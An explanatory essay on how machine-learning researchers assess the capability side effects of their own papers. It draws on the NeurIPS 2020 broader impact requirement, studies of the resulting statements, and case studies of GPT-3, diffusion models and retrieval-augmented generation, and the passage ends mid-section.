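# How researchers judge the capability side effects of their own work

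## What authors are asked to judge

A capability side effect is the contribution that research makes to AI capability beyond its stated aim. Capability means what an AI system can do, how well it does it, and how cheaply. A method that halves the cost of training a model therefore adds to capability even if the finished model can do nothing new. The term is most useful for research with another goal, such as making AI systems safer or fairer, or understanding what happens inside them (interpretability). Since 2020, machine-learning conferences have asked authors to describe the consequences of their own papers, and some safety researchers have asked more directly about gains in capability. An author who answers is making a self-assessment, which is a judgement about the merit or consequences of one's own paper.

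When companies train language models, the systems behind chatbots, a safety result can also be a capability result. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that a model first goes through pretraining on text and then through reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards good outputs. In that later stage, models learn to solve science problems and write code, and also to be helpful, honest and harmless. Suppose a safety team finds a way for a model to learn more from each reward, and uses it to train a model that refuses dangerous requests more reliably. The algorithm isn't specific to refusals, so another team can use it with programming exercises to train a model that programs better for the same money.

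A model that reliably does what its user asked is both safer and a better product than one that does not. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, which includes a questionnaire for safety researchers, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) count helpfulness and carrying out clear instructions as general capabilities, alongside reasoning and planning. They call the capability side effects of safety research "capabilities externalities", after the economists' word for effects on people outside a transaction.

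Researchers still disagree about where capability work begins. In November 2026 several tried to define it, because they wanted AI companies to limit the computing power they spend on making models more capable. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, count any work with a positive effect on capability, including work that also helps safety, and concede that a crisp definition is hard to give. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, found the boundaries too fuzzy to sort activities by whether they will really improve capability, so they proposed a rougher classification that errs towards calling things capability work. This is sensible for a regulator, who can tolerate false alarms, but not much help to an author who has to say what a particular result will do.

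### Four questions in one

To judge well whether a paper advances capability, authors need to know what the result makes possible, who will use it, when it would have appeared anyway, and what safety benefit there is to weigh against the capability gain. They are well placed to supply some of this information but know almost nothing about the rest.

Authors know most about what their result makes possible. They ran the experiments, they remember the variants that failed, and they can often tell a trick that suits one dataset from a method that would work almost anywhere. But their knowledge stops at the largest experiment they could run. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses improvements that help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In an example with invented numbers, Davidson describes a design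 that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ arithmetic operations and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* relays experiments in which Hans Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer, the 2017 network design on which today's language models are based, with an older design, the LSTM. At about 10¹⁵ operations, the Transformer was about 6 times as efficient, meaning that it needed a sixth of the computing power for the same performance. At about 10¹⁷, it was 28 times as efficient. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate a factor of about 91 for the amount of computing used in the original 2017 work. Even the two measured figures show that a group testing only at the smaller scale could have reported its gain honestly and still have underestimated, by a large factor, the gain for someone with more computing power.

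Whether anyone uses a result depends on people the author has never met, many of them at companies that keep their methods secret. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had unusually deep access to Anthropic when it prepared its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic still redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, saying it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". An author at a university sees far less than METR did, and cannot find out whether a company tried the same method two years ago, is about to adopt it, or will never read the paper.

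The hardest thing for authors to judge is when the result would have appeared anyway. This determines the paper's counterfactual impact, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Suppose a method lets developers reach a given level of capability with 20 percent less computing power, and a rival group would have published it six months later. The paper's impact is then six months of that saving, plus whatever other people built on the method in the meantime. If the rival was a week behind, the paper changed almost nothing. To judge this, an author would need to know about other groups' unpublished work.

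Authors who lack that knowledge can still appeal to replaceability, the claim that someone else would soon have produced the same result. In *Your speculations about capabilities are not automatically safe*, Cameron D. (2026) describes a version of this argument used by safety-minded people who write about capability. They argue that the people who build these systems have thought about the matter longer and harder, so an outsider's writing tells them nothing new and does no harm. Cameron D. used to accept this argument but now rejects it, partly because some questions have many interlocking parts and many plausible approaches, and even experts who have studied them for years may not have tried every one. This seems a sound reason not to use the argument as a blanket excuse, though it doesn't follow that any given paper told a company something new.

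Authors are also asked to judge the safety benefit. They know what they were aiming for and how much their own measurements improved, but the benefit in the world depends on uptake and timing, as the side effect does. Authors can easily be inconsistent in judging the two. An author who expects developers to adopt the safety method should also expect them to notice its other uses. If both gains come from the same method and someone else would soon have found the capability gain, someone would probably soon have found the safety gain too. The benefit can also add to the side effect, since a company can sell a model sooner once it misbehaves less. To compare the two, Hendrycks and Mazeika ask whether a paper improves the balance between safety and general capabilities, and they treat a clear side effect as some evidence, though not decisive, that it doesn't.

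### Why one paper can matter

Much of AI capability comes from better methods rather than larger machines, so an author has reason to think a single paper could make a difference, even in an industry that builds enormous data centres. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains this with a curve that relates the computing power used in training to the capability of the resulting model. A new technique, such as a better way of filtering the training data, shifts the whole curve, so developers can reach the same capability with less computing power or a higher capability with the same amount.

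In a document of December 2026, Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier, and public estimates of the computing used had typically been too high. According to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report by the Chinese news outlet IT之家, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish added that progress may speed up further as AI takes on more of the research into algorithms. Outside the company, Ho and colleagues also estimate rapid progress in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), with algorithmic efficiency rising about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that costs $6 million in computing this year would cost about $1 million next year.

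Some of the growth came from the same stage of training in which models learn to be harmless. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), a summary of Kaplan's figures, lists three successive Claude models (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet) with nearly identical pretraining results. They scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. Anthropic did not run all its evaluations in the same configuration, so the gaps may not be exact. Still, the figures make the earlier example of the refusal-training team more plausible, because a better reinforcement learning method is very useful to people who have no interest in refusals.

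Even so, a given paper may matter little. Kaplan's claim covers all algorithmic progress, including the large part that companies never publish, so it doesn't show how much of the growth began in public papers. Ideas also need testing, and Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) makes a similar point with a simple model by Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to research labour raised to the power 0.55, times the computing power available for experiments raised to the power 0.45. Doubling both inputs doubles progress, but doubling labour alone raises it by only about 46 percent. A published idea may therefore contribute very little to progress until someone with a large budget tries it.

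Most papers probably add almost nothing to capability, while a few, such as the Transformer paper, add a great deal. This makes it hard for authors to judge their own work. "Probably negligible" is a reasonable guess about a paper picked at random, but an author whose paper turned out to be a rare exception would have written the same thing.

### The proposal of 2018

Requiring authors to publish such judgements is a fairly new idea in computing. In March 2018 the ACM's Future of Computing Academy, a group of younger computer scientists chaired by Brent Hecht, then at Northwestern University, proposed a change to peer review. The proposal is archived as *It's Time to Do Something* by Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues (2021). Its twelve authors complained that computing researchers advertised the benefits of their work but not its drawbacks, and compared this to a medical profession that wrote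 about the benefits of treatments and ignored the side effects.

Hecht and colleagues asked authors to discuss all "reasonable" broader impacts, positive and negative, perhaps in a section near the end of the paper. Authors were to support these claims with references, as they would any others. As a first test of what was reasonable, Hecht and colleagues suggested that authors address any harm relevant to the paper that the media had reported on widely. Where the harm seemed likely to outweigh the good, authors were to name the technologies or policies that might make the overall impact positive.

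Reviewers were supposed to enforce this. Gibney (2018), in *The ethics of computer science*, described the policy as requiring researchers to disclose their work's impacts or have their papers rejected. Hecht and colleagues wanted reviewers to reject papers that misrepresented their impacts. A paper that everyone agreed would do more harm than good could still be published, though they thought universities should count a pattern of such projects against a researcher in hiring and tenure decisions. They were stricter about grant proposals, because they thought taxpayers should not have to fund research that hurts them. In one of their examples, researchers proposing robots to care for older people at home would have to discuss the jobs at stake, in a sector that employed over a million people in the United States, and then either argue that the net effect was good or say what further work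 would make it so.

An author could have met the 2018 standard in full without considering whether the paper made AI systems in general more powerful. The harms in the worked examples are of other kinds, such as lost jobs, low pay, lost privacy, discrimination and carbon emissions. In the example about data storage and graphics processors, the chips that AI runs on, "impressive new capabilities" appear as a benefit. Hecht recalled in Quartz's *Computer scientists will enforce rules for AI ethics* that after entering the field in 2008 he had agonized over how to get people interested in the risks of AI research at all. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, began to require a statement of broader impact from every author.

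### Why a self-assessment goes wrong

An author who wrongly writes that a paper has no notable effect on capability may have had no way to know, may have had no reason to try to find out, or may have tried and reasoned towards a welcome answer. Hecht and colleagues anticipated all three possibilities in 2018, and were more worried about some than others.

They answered the complaint that nobody can foresee a technology's uses by saying that authors already predict uses whenever they promise benefits, and that many harms had been plain for years, such as the threat of self-driving vehicles to drivers' jobs. This is a good reply about kinds of use, but it is weaker for capability side effects, where the judgment depends heavily on timing and on what other groups have not published. A researcher can see that a training method would work for programming as well as refusals and still have no idea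 whether another group would have published it within the month.

Lack of incentive is a more ordinary problem. If a careful statement takes days, a vague one takes ten minutes, and reviewers treat them alike, most people will write the vague one. Hecht and colleagues expected such "boilerplate" and thought it better than silence. *The Case for Anticipating Undesirable Consequences of Computing Innovations* cites its authors' earlier finding that many computer scientists see the value of anticipating the dangers of their research but tend to deal with them only in hindsight. These researchers seem to be aware of the issue already. Incentives are also the problem when an author recognises a side effect but has no reason to report it and so leaves it out.

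Psychologists have run experiments on motivated reasoning, in which people weigh evidence to reach the conclusion they want, usually without noticing. Hecht and colleagues described something similar when they wrote of the "rose-colored glasses" through which computing researchers view their work. Safety researchers have an extra reason to see their work favorably, because a large capability side effect would mean that a project meant to reduce a danger had added to it.

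These explanations predict different mistakes. If authors simply cannot know, they should err in both directions, with some worrying about side effects that never occur, and a disinterested expert with the same information should do no better. If they have no reason to try, their statements should be short and interchangeable, and should improve once somebody checks them. If their reasoning is motivated, they should err towards calling their work harmless, and extra effort may only produce a better-argued excuse. But a hurried author will probably err in the same direction without any self-deception, by borrowing from the paper's introduction, which is written to promote the work. An optimistic statement is therefore weak evidence of motivated reasoning unless it stays optimistic when the author has a good reason to get the answer right.

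## The NeurIPS 2020 requirement and what authors wrote

In February 2020 the NeurIPS program chairs announced that every paper submitted that year would have to include a broader impact statement. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers* (2020) asked authors to discuss the "ethical aspects and future societal consequences" of their work, including both positive and negative outcomes. The statement did not count towards the eight-page limit.

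*Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) compares the NeurIPS rule with what several other institutions already asked researchers about the consequences of their work. University ethics boards mostly consider harm to the people who take part in a study. Funding agencies ask about wider effects, but mainly about benefits, and they ask before the work begins. NeurIPS asked about both benefits and harms, including harms from uses that other people might find years later, and it asked after the research was finished. By then, an author who noticed a worrying side effect could describe it or hold the paper back, but could no longer plan a different project.

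### The exemption for general work

In its FAQ, NeurIPS (2020) told authors they could call the discussion not applicable if their work was very theoretical or "general enough that there is no particular application foreseen". For theoretical papers, the chairs supplied a sentence to use: "This work does not present any foreseeable societal consequence".

The chairs presumably wanted to spare people from inventing applications for a theorem, which is reasonable. But a general method, such as a better way to train any neural network, isn't tied to a particular application either, because it could be used in nearly all of them. So researchers whose papers were most likely to have a large capability side effect could comply in full with one sentence.

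Everyone else had little guidance on what a good statement looked like. The chairs linked to the 2018 proposal by Hecht and colleagues, a blog post by Hecht, a guide from the Centre for the Governance of AI (a research group then at Oxford) and one example. They also gave authors three sentence openings to complete, about benefits, negative consequences and what might happen if the system failed.

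In the comments on Ofer's 2020 post on the forum LessWrong, *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement*, David Kristoffersson predicted that without guidance on how to analyse consequences, people would think of wildly different things. Gordon Seidoh Worley expected some "extra fluff sections" but still thought the rule was a small win, because it might make concern about safety more normal in the field.

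### Whether a candid statement could sink a paper

The chairs stated in the FAQ that a paper could not be rejected solely because of its statement. However, they warned in the call for papers that they might reject a paper on ethical grounds regardless of its scientific quality, for example if its methods or data reinforced unfair bias or if its main purpose was to cause injury.

NeurIPS's *Reviewer Guidelines* (2020) had reviewers judge separately whether the authors had adequately addressed broader impact and whether the paper raised ethical concerns. Reviewers who answered "yes" to the second question flagged the paper, but were not to let the flag influence their score. If the senior reviewer in charge of the paper shared the concern, ethics specialists would examine it. The computer scientist Michael Littman said in VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal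 impact* (2020) that acceptance would then depend on those specialists, and that the norms for broader impact statements were "not yet well established".

In *The NeurIPS 2020 broader impacts experiment*, Jessica Hullman (2020), a computer scientist who did not publish at NeurIPS, tried to reconcile the official messages and concluded that reviewers could presumably object to the work itself but not to a badly written statement. But if a reviewer sees nothing wrong with a paper until the author's statement points out a danger, the reviewer can flag the paper and the ethics specialists can reject it. Strictly speaking, the paper has not been rejected solely because of the statement, but the author would have done better not to mention the danger. Hullman thought it would be "slightly safer" for an author with private knowledge of a problem not to share it.

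Authors could rationally leave something out for this reason, without deceiving themselves. This applies less to capability side effects than to other harms, though. The chairs listed unfair bias and a primary purpose of harm or injury as grounds for rejection, and a method that makes AI systems cheaper to train falls under neither. An author who admitted to speeding up AI in general would probably have risked less than one who admitted that a dataset was biased.

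Hullman quotes the chairs' figures on impact sections and ethics review. About 9 percent of submissions had no impact section. The chairs rejected none of them for that, but required a section in the final version of accepted papers. Most submissions had a section of about 100 words. The chairs had invited 22 ethics reviewers, who looked at the thirteen papers that had both strong technical reviews and an ethics flag. The chairs rejected four of these on ethical grounds and accepted seven conditionally. Some of the seven needed thorough revisions to their impact statements, and others needed changes such as the removal of a problematic dataset.

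According to *My Criteria for Reviewing Papers* (2020), a blog post by a machine-learning researcher, the conference received 9,454 submissions that year, so roughly one in 730 got as far as an ethics review. Candour was therefore a small risk on average, but authors could not have known this when they submitted in June. They could not learn much from the outcome either. *The Ethics Board* (2021), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, points out that outsiders could not tell which criteria had led to the rejection of the four papers.

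### What could go wrong, and what did

Prunkl and colleagues published their analysis in February 2021, before the first studies of the final statements, and listed six risks. The statements might be uninformative, biased or too speculative. Researchers might come to think that a short passage is enough to foresee what a technology will do to society, which would trivialise the subject. They might find the task a burden and turn against responsible research more generally. Readers might feel falsely secure because a statement omitted or understated a danger. The requirement might give people ideas that the organisers did not intend, such as that individual technical researchers are the best judges of their own work. The research community might become polarised.

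Prunkl and colleagues had several reasons to expect weak statements. Researchers face tight deadlines, and writing the statement takes time away from the paper. Employers may have a commercial interest in playing down certain risks. Prunkl and colleagues also name motivated reasoning as a possible cause of gaps, though they offer no evidence of it from NeurIPS.

A useful precedent is a trial by Owen and Goldberg, in which British nanoscience researchers applying for a grant had to list any potential environmental, health, societal or other impacts of their innovation. Very few applicants wrote about environmental impacts, and none wrote about future effects on society. Most wrote about fairly minor risks, such as laboratory safety. In interviews, these applicants said they had felt "out of their depth" because nobody had told them how to assess impacts. Those who dealt more fully with the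 larger issues had brought in specialists from other disciplines. The applicants seem to have answered the part of the question they knew how to answer, and AI researchers asked about effects on society could easily do the same.

Several of the six risks did appear. In *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) found evidence of poor quality and thought that the many very short statements might also be a sign that authors were trivialising the task. They also mention a backlash on social media. They could not judge polarisation from the statements, and a statement's text does not show whether it gave somebody else a false sense of security. Carolyn Ashurst had also worked on the list of risks and on the guide from the Centre for the Governance of AI, so the check was not fully independent, but she and her colleagues published their data for others to examine.

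### The 1,898 statements

Ashurst and colleagues extracted the statement from each of the 1,898 papers in the published proceedings. These were the accepted papers, about a fifth of the submissions, so the dataset can't be used to tell whether rejected papers had better or worse statements.

The statements had a mean length of 169 words, or about seven sentences, and a median of 138 words. A few very long ones pulled the mean up. The shortest was "Not applicable". The longest, at 4,337 words, was in the paper that introduced OpenAI's language model GPT-3.

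To count opt-outs, Ashurst and colleagues assumed that anyone who wrote more than 60 words had made an attempt. They sorted the 361 shorter statements by hand and labelled 185 as opt-outs, or 10 percent of all papers. Some statements were hard to sort. Some authors implied that a statement did not apply to them and then mentioned real-world applications, and one group wrote that their method "brings risk" without saying what the risk was. Ashurst and colleagues counted 45 of the 74 statements that seemed ambiguous as opt-outs. The ambiguous cases make little difference to the overall rate, which would have been about 7 percent if they had counted none of them and about 11 percent if they had counted all of them.

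The 60-word cutoff matters more. Authors count as having opted in even if they took 80 words to explain that their work was too abstract to affect anyone, or wrote a long paragraph about benefits to other machine-learning researchers and nothing about society. It is probably safest to read the 10 percent as the share of authors who openly declined. The share who wrote nothing informative must be higher, but word counts can't measure it because, as Ashurst and colleagues note in the published version of their paper, a statement's length is no guide to its content or quality.

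Authors opted out in 25 percent of theory papers and 24 percent of optimization papers, compared with 2 percent of applications papers and 1 percent of papers on the social aspects of machine learning. Optimization is the study of how to find the best solution to a mathematical problem, and it includes the procedures that train neural networks. Theory and optimization together supplied about 17 percent of the papers but more than 40 percent of the opt-outs. Theorists may well have nothing to report, but optimization researchers opted out about as often, even though a faster optimization procedure can make training cheaper for everybody who uses it.

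Authors opted out in 7 percent of papers written entirely in industry, 11 percent of purely academic papers and 9 percent of collaborations. This is some evidence against commercial pressure being the main problem, but the industry figure rests on only eight opt-outs. An employer who wants to avoid embarrassment may also prefer a careful page about minor risks to a refusal, so little can be inferred from the comparison about what anyone left out.

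To measure tone, Ashurst and colleagues used WordNet, a database of related English words, to list synonyms for "positive", "negative", "strength" and "limitation". They counted how often words from each list appeared, excluding negated uses. The average statement contained 4.6 positive words and 3.6 negative ones. Ninety percent of statements had at least one positive word, and 80 percent had at least one negative word. Strength and limitation words were less common but more unevenly balanced, averaging 1.3 and 0.6 per statement.

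Ashurst and colleagues rightly call these counts a crude proxy. An author who writes that a method could be used in healthcare surely means this as a benefit, but the sentence may contain no words from the positive list. A sentence about false positives in medical screening describes a failure, but the word "positive" could add to the positive count. An author can also add to the negative count without naming a harm, by writing only that "negative consequences" are possible. The counts fit the impression that authors wrote more readily about benefits, but the difference of one word per statement doesn't measure how one-sided the statements were.

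### Capability gains among the benefits

The best evidence on what authors wrote comes from Nanayakkara and colleagues, who closely read a sample of 300 statements and sorted their content into themes. One statement could cover several themes.

| Theme | Share of the 300 statements |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | 30% |
| Bias | 24% |
| Robustness and reliability | 21% |
| Privacy | 19% |
| Generalizability | 15% |
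| Accuracy | 13% |
| Environment | 10% |
| Interpretability | 10% |
| Labor | 6% |

Authors mentioned efficiency more often than bias or privacy, the harms people most readily associate with AI ethics. Efficiency, generalizability and accuracy are the themes most closely related to capability, and authors mostly presented all three as benefits.

So authors noticed capability gains in their own work, and many reported them without being asked. An author who writes that a method halves the cost of training has described a capability side effect fairly exactly. But they didn't consider that such a gain might also belong among the possible harms.

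Whether efficiency belongs among a paper's benefits depends on what people do with the savings. Suppose training a model costs $10 million and a new method halves the cost. A hospital that needs one model of a certain quality will save $5 million and use less electricity. A company competing to build the strongest model will probably still spend $10 million and get a model that would have cost $20 million before. Authors who praised efficiency for its benefits to the environment or to researchers with little money were thinking of users like the hospital. That is often fair, but the company can use the method too.

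Generalizability is similarly ambiguous. Most machine-learning researchers see it as plainly good for a method to work on many kinds of data, because a method that works on only one is fragile and not very interesting. But generalizability also makes a method easier to adopt for purposes the author never considered. The more an author stresses it as a strength, the harder it is to argue that the work will be used only for its stated aim.

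None of this is good evidence of motivated reasoning. Many researchers sincerely believe that more capable AI is better for the world, so they have no reason to list a capability gain as a harm. Official guidance has encouraged the same view. The later NeurIPS checklist for authors, reproduced in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024), gives "improving the efficiency and accessibility of ML" as an example of how to mitigate negative impacts. An author who followed that advice would present a capability gain as a way to reduce some other harm.

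### "Only an improvement"

Some authors considered misuse but argued that their paper was unlikely to add to it, because it only improved on something people could already do. Biggs and colleagues made this argument in the impact statement of *3D Multi-bodies* (2020), which presents a method for producing a set of plausible three-dimensional models of a person's body from an ambiguous picture. They accepted that bad actors might misuse technology for understanding people in images. But they wrote that their method improved an existing capability rather than introducing a radically new one, so it was unlikely to make misuse easier when anyone could already get the technology.

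This reasoning has some merit. Slightly better software changes little if a malicious user can already do the job well enough with last year's version, or if the obstacle to misuse is something else, such as getting the images. It also helps for an author to say that a paper is a modest step, since readers might otherwise assume that it makes something new possible.

This argument fails in general, though, because better and cheaper performance can make a misuse practical. For example, a camera system might look for a certain posture in a crowd of 10,000 people. If an early version wrongly picks out one person in ten, the operator gets about 1,000 false alarms and switches it off. If a later version wrongly picks out one in a thousand, the operator gets about ten and can send someone to check each of them. Both versions attempt the same task, but only the later one is useful for surveillance.

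Small improvements also compound. Nineteen successive improvements of 10 percent each produce a slightly more than sixfold gain, about the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency that Ho and colleagues estimate. All nineteen groups of authors could honestly write that they had only improved an existing capability, but if each concluded that its paper therefore added nothing, together they would have overlooked the whole sixfold gain.

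Authors who argue that their improvement is too small to help a malicious user tend to apply this argument only to harms. It is hard to see why the same improvement would be large enough to help patients or drivers. A reader can reasonably expect the statement to use the same estimate of the paper's effect for benefits and harms.

Saying that a paper is a small step is different from saying that it is replaceable, meaning that someone else was about to do the same work. An author can be right about one and wrong about the other. Either claim would be more informative with a number, such as how much the error rate fell or what became affordable as a result.

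The habit probably extended beyond one paper. Ashurst and colleagues found that some authors considered only whether their work introduced new societal impacts, while others considered only immediate impacts, such as those within the next six months. Either restriction would exclude most capability side effects. The later NeurIPS checklist is better on this point than on efficiency. It includes the example that improving the quality of generative models could help people produce deepfakes for disinformation.

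### How authors went about it

*Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (Abuhamad and Rheault, 2020) reports a survey of how researchers had written their broader impact statements. Abuhamad and Rheault, who worked at the Canadian company Element AI, distributed an anonymous questionnaire through Slack, email lists and social media. Fifty people answered, 37 of whom had submitted a paper to NeurIPS.

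Of those who had submitted, 83.8 percent wrote the statement with their co-authors and no outside help. The vast majority spent less than two hours on it, and just under half spent less than one. More than three quarters believed that reviewers had not considered the statements at all, and almost 90 percent found it unclear how reviewers would judge whether a statement was adequate. Even so, 43.2 percent were confident or very confident that their own statement was adequate.

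The last two figures are a bit odd, because some people must have been confident of meeting a standard they could not describe. Perhaps they correctly inferred that the standard was low. The chairs rejected no paper for lacking a statement, and most respondents who spent less than an hour on theirs got their papers accepted.

In the free-text answers, one respondent wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Another called the statement one more burden on overworked researchers, and a third admitted to not having been "particularly rigorous about it". Some said they did not feel qualified. Some supporters of the requirement valued the thinking more than the text, and one said that it "forces researchers to reflect on the impact of their research". When respondents were asked what would have helped most, 92 percent chose examples of statements.

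These numbers are imprecise because only 37 authors responded. Each person accounts for almost 3 percentage points, and the 16 percent who sought help were six people. The respondents chose to answer, probably because they felt more strongly about the requirement than most authors, though it's not obvious in which direction. The sample also doesn't look representative, since most of the hurried authors had papers accepted, while NeurIPS accepted only about 20 percent of submissions in 2020. Abuhamad and Rheault acknowledge that they did not compare their respondents with the wider population. The survey is decent evidence that some authors treated the statement as a chore to finish in an hour, but it is too small and selective to be good evidence of how many did.

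### Were the statements perfunctory?

Most of the broader impact statements that NeurIPS required in 2020 were probably perfunctory. Half had 138 words or fewer, and nearly a fifth had 60 or fewer. Some authors worked mechanically through the four bullet points in the official template. Some wrote nothing about harms, and others wrote only about effects on their own technical field.

But length is weaker evidence than it looks. The example the chairs gave authors to follow had a 191-word impact discussion, so a 169-word statement was roughly as long as the chairs seemed to want. A short statement can also be complete if the method is narrow.

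Theorists' responses suggest that not everyone treated the requirement as a formality. Theorists could opt out without penalty by using a single sentence that the chairs had written for them, but Ashurst and colleagues still counted an attempt at a statement in three quarters of the theory papers. That figure does not measure serious thought, because the attempts averaged well under 200 words and the 60-word rule counts some empty ones. It does suggest that many authors were willing to try when they had nothing to gain by it. A few used the unlimited space to write at length, and a few brought in outside help.

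Many authors seem to have made a small, honest effort under a rule that rewarded no more than that. Ashurst and colleagues also blame the incentives, since authors had to include a statement but it didn't have to meet any standard of quality. People with no reason to try harder would likely write short, formulaic statements. The reason for the favourable tone is less clear. It could come from motivated reasoning or a habit of promoting one's own work. Ashurst and colleagues also consider it possible that authors may have misunderstood "broader impact", a phrase already familiar from grant applications, where researchers use it to advertise the good their project will do.

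More effort would not necessarily have revealed capability side effects. The most common societal terms in the statements were privacy, fairness, robustness and safety, which the field had discussed for years. An author could spend a week on these issues, consult an ethicist, write a thorough statement and still list "trains twice as fast" as a benefit, because nobody had asked whether faster training might be a problem.

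## What four influential 2020 papers said about themselves

The expectations in some of the 2020 broader impact statements can now be compared with what happened. Four papers from that year's NeurIPS are useful for this comparison because developers widely adopted their methods. One introduced GPT-3, and the other three introduced or improved methods for training language models on people's preferences, generating images by removing noise, and letting a language model look things up before it answers.

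These four papers were hand-picked and stand out only in hindsight, so they can't show how often authors overlook a large effect. Hindsight also makes outcomes look more predictable than they were. A fairer test of what authors could have foreseen is whether the facts they needed were already in their own paper or in what colleagues were saying at the time.

### GPT-3

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presented GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. That was ten times as many as any earlier model of the same general design. Earlier models usually needed extra training on thousands of examples for each new task. GPT-3 could attempt many tasks when given an instruction and a few examples, and larger versions were better at this.

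The impact statement by Brown and colleagues was the longest of the year. It alone raised the mean length for the 35 papers on language processing from 223 words to 340, according to Ashurst and colleagues, who also note that the paper won a best paper award. Brown and colleagues listed the benefits in one sentence, including better search engines and automatic code completion, and then concentrated on harms. They explained that they wanted to encourage research on the harms, and did not necessarily think the harms were greater than the benefits.

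"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", which introduced GPT-3, warned that people could misuse language models for disinformation, spam, phishing, fraudulent essays and other harmful activities that rely on text. To judge how soon this might happen, the researchers monitored forums where people discussed disinformation, malware and fraud, and asked professional threat analysts about better-funded groups, such as those backed by states. They found talk of misuse after the release of GPT-2, its predecessor, but no successful use. They concluded that the threat from less skilled groups was not immediate, but suspected that AI researchers would eventually build models "sufficiently consistent and steerable" to interest malicious users more.

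"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the GPT-3 paper, also reports measurements of bias and energy use. For 83 percent of 388 occupations, GPT-3 was more likely to continue a sentence with a male word than a female one. Generating 100 pages of text took about 0.4 kilowatt-hours. But the paper does not discuss lost jobs, whether GPT-3 would speed up AI in general, or how rival companies might react. It mentions other developers as people to coordinate with against misuse.

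"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the GPT-3 paper, includes expectations about capability in its list of contributions and its limitations section. The list credits Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, both now at Anthropic, with predicting that a giant language model would show continued gains. The limitations section suggests learning goals from people, using reinforcement learning and adding images. Some of this work was probably already under way, since four of the GPT-3 authors also worked on the summarization paper that OpenAI released about four months later.

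Steerable models arrived within two years. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to do what users ask. InstructGPT produced less toxic text than GPT-3 when researchers asked for respectful text, and much more when they asked for toxic text. This is roughly the change that Brown and colleagues thought would attract malicious users.

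Developers also kept building larger models. OpenAI used about 3 × 10²³ operations to train GPT-3. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) lists estimates that OpenAI's later GPT-4.5 took roughly 670 times as many and xAI's Grok-3 almost 1,500 times as many. Continued growth was foreseeable in 2020. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a report on a discussion of GPT-3, records that several participants expected much larger models to keep improving. Nobody could have known how much companies would spend or which would lead, but the GPT-3 authors themselves expected further gains in capability, and leaving out that prospect was their statement's biggest omission.

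### Diffusion models

Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, showed that a method called diffusion could generate high-quality images, which as far as they knew nobody had demonstrated before. In training, the computer mixes a picture x₀ with random noise ε:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

Over 1,000 steps, ᾱ_t falls from almost 1, where the picture is nearly intact, to almost 0, where only noise is left. A neural network learns to estimate the noise at every step. To make a new picture, the computer starts with pure noise and uses the network's estimates to remove it gradually.

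In fewer than 300 words, Ho and colleagues wrote that their work might "amplify any impacts" of generative models, which produce new images, sound or text. They warned of fake pictures and videos of prominent people made for political purposes, and noted that better models might produce fakes without the subtle flaws that made them detectable. They also worried that generated images would spread across the internet and reinforce the biases in datasets collected from it. The benefits they mentioned included data compression, art, photography, music, and help with other machine-learning tasks.

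By 2024, people were using diffusion models to generate images and video, design proteins and materials, and forecast the weather (Turner, Diaconu and colleagues, *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models in Six Simple Steps*, 2024). Ho and colleagues had foreseen the artistic uses. They did not name proteins or weather, but they said in their conclusion that they looked forward to trying other kinds of data, and the formula does not require x₀ to be an image. So an expert could have predicted that the method would spread to other fields, though perhaps not which ones.

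Diffusion's popularity would have been much harder to predict. On a standard test with small images, Ho and colleagues scored 3.17 on a measure where lower is better, against 3.26 for the best comparable rival. On another measure, where higher is better, the rival led by 9.74 to 9.46. These results showed that diffusion was competitive, but not how widely people would use it.

The remark about amplifying impacts is the closest any of the four groups came to describing a general effect on AI. It would have been more useful if it had indicated how large the effect might be or which impacts the authors meant. As written, it would fit almost any paper that improved a generative model.

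### Retrieval-augmented generation

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, joined a language model to a search system. The search system finds the most relevant of 21 million short Wikipedia passages, and the language model uses them to answer a question. The combined system, whose language model had only 400 million parameters, got 44.5 percent of a standard set of questions right. A model with 11 billion parameters that had to answer from memory got 36.6 percent.

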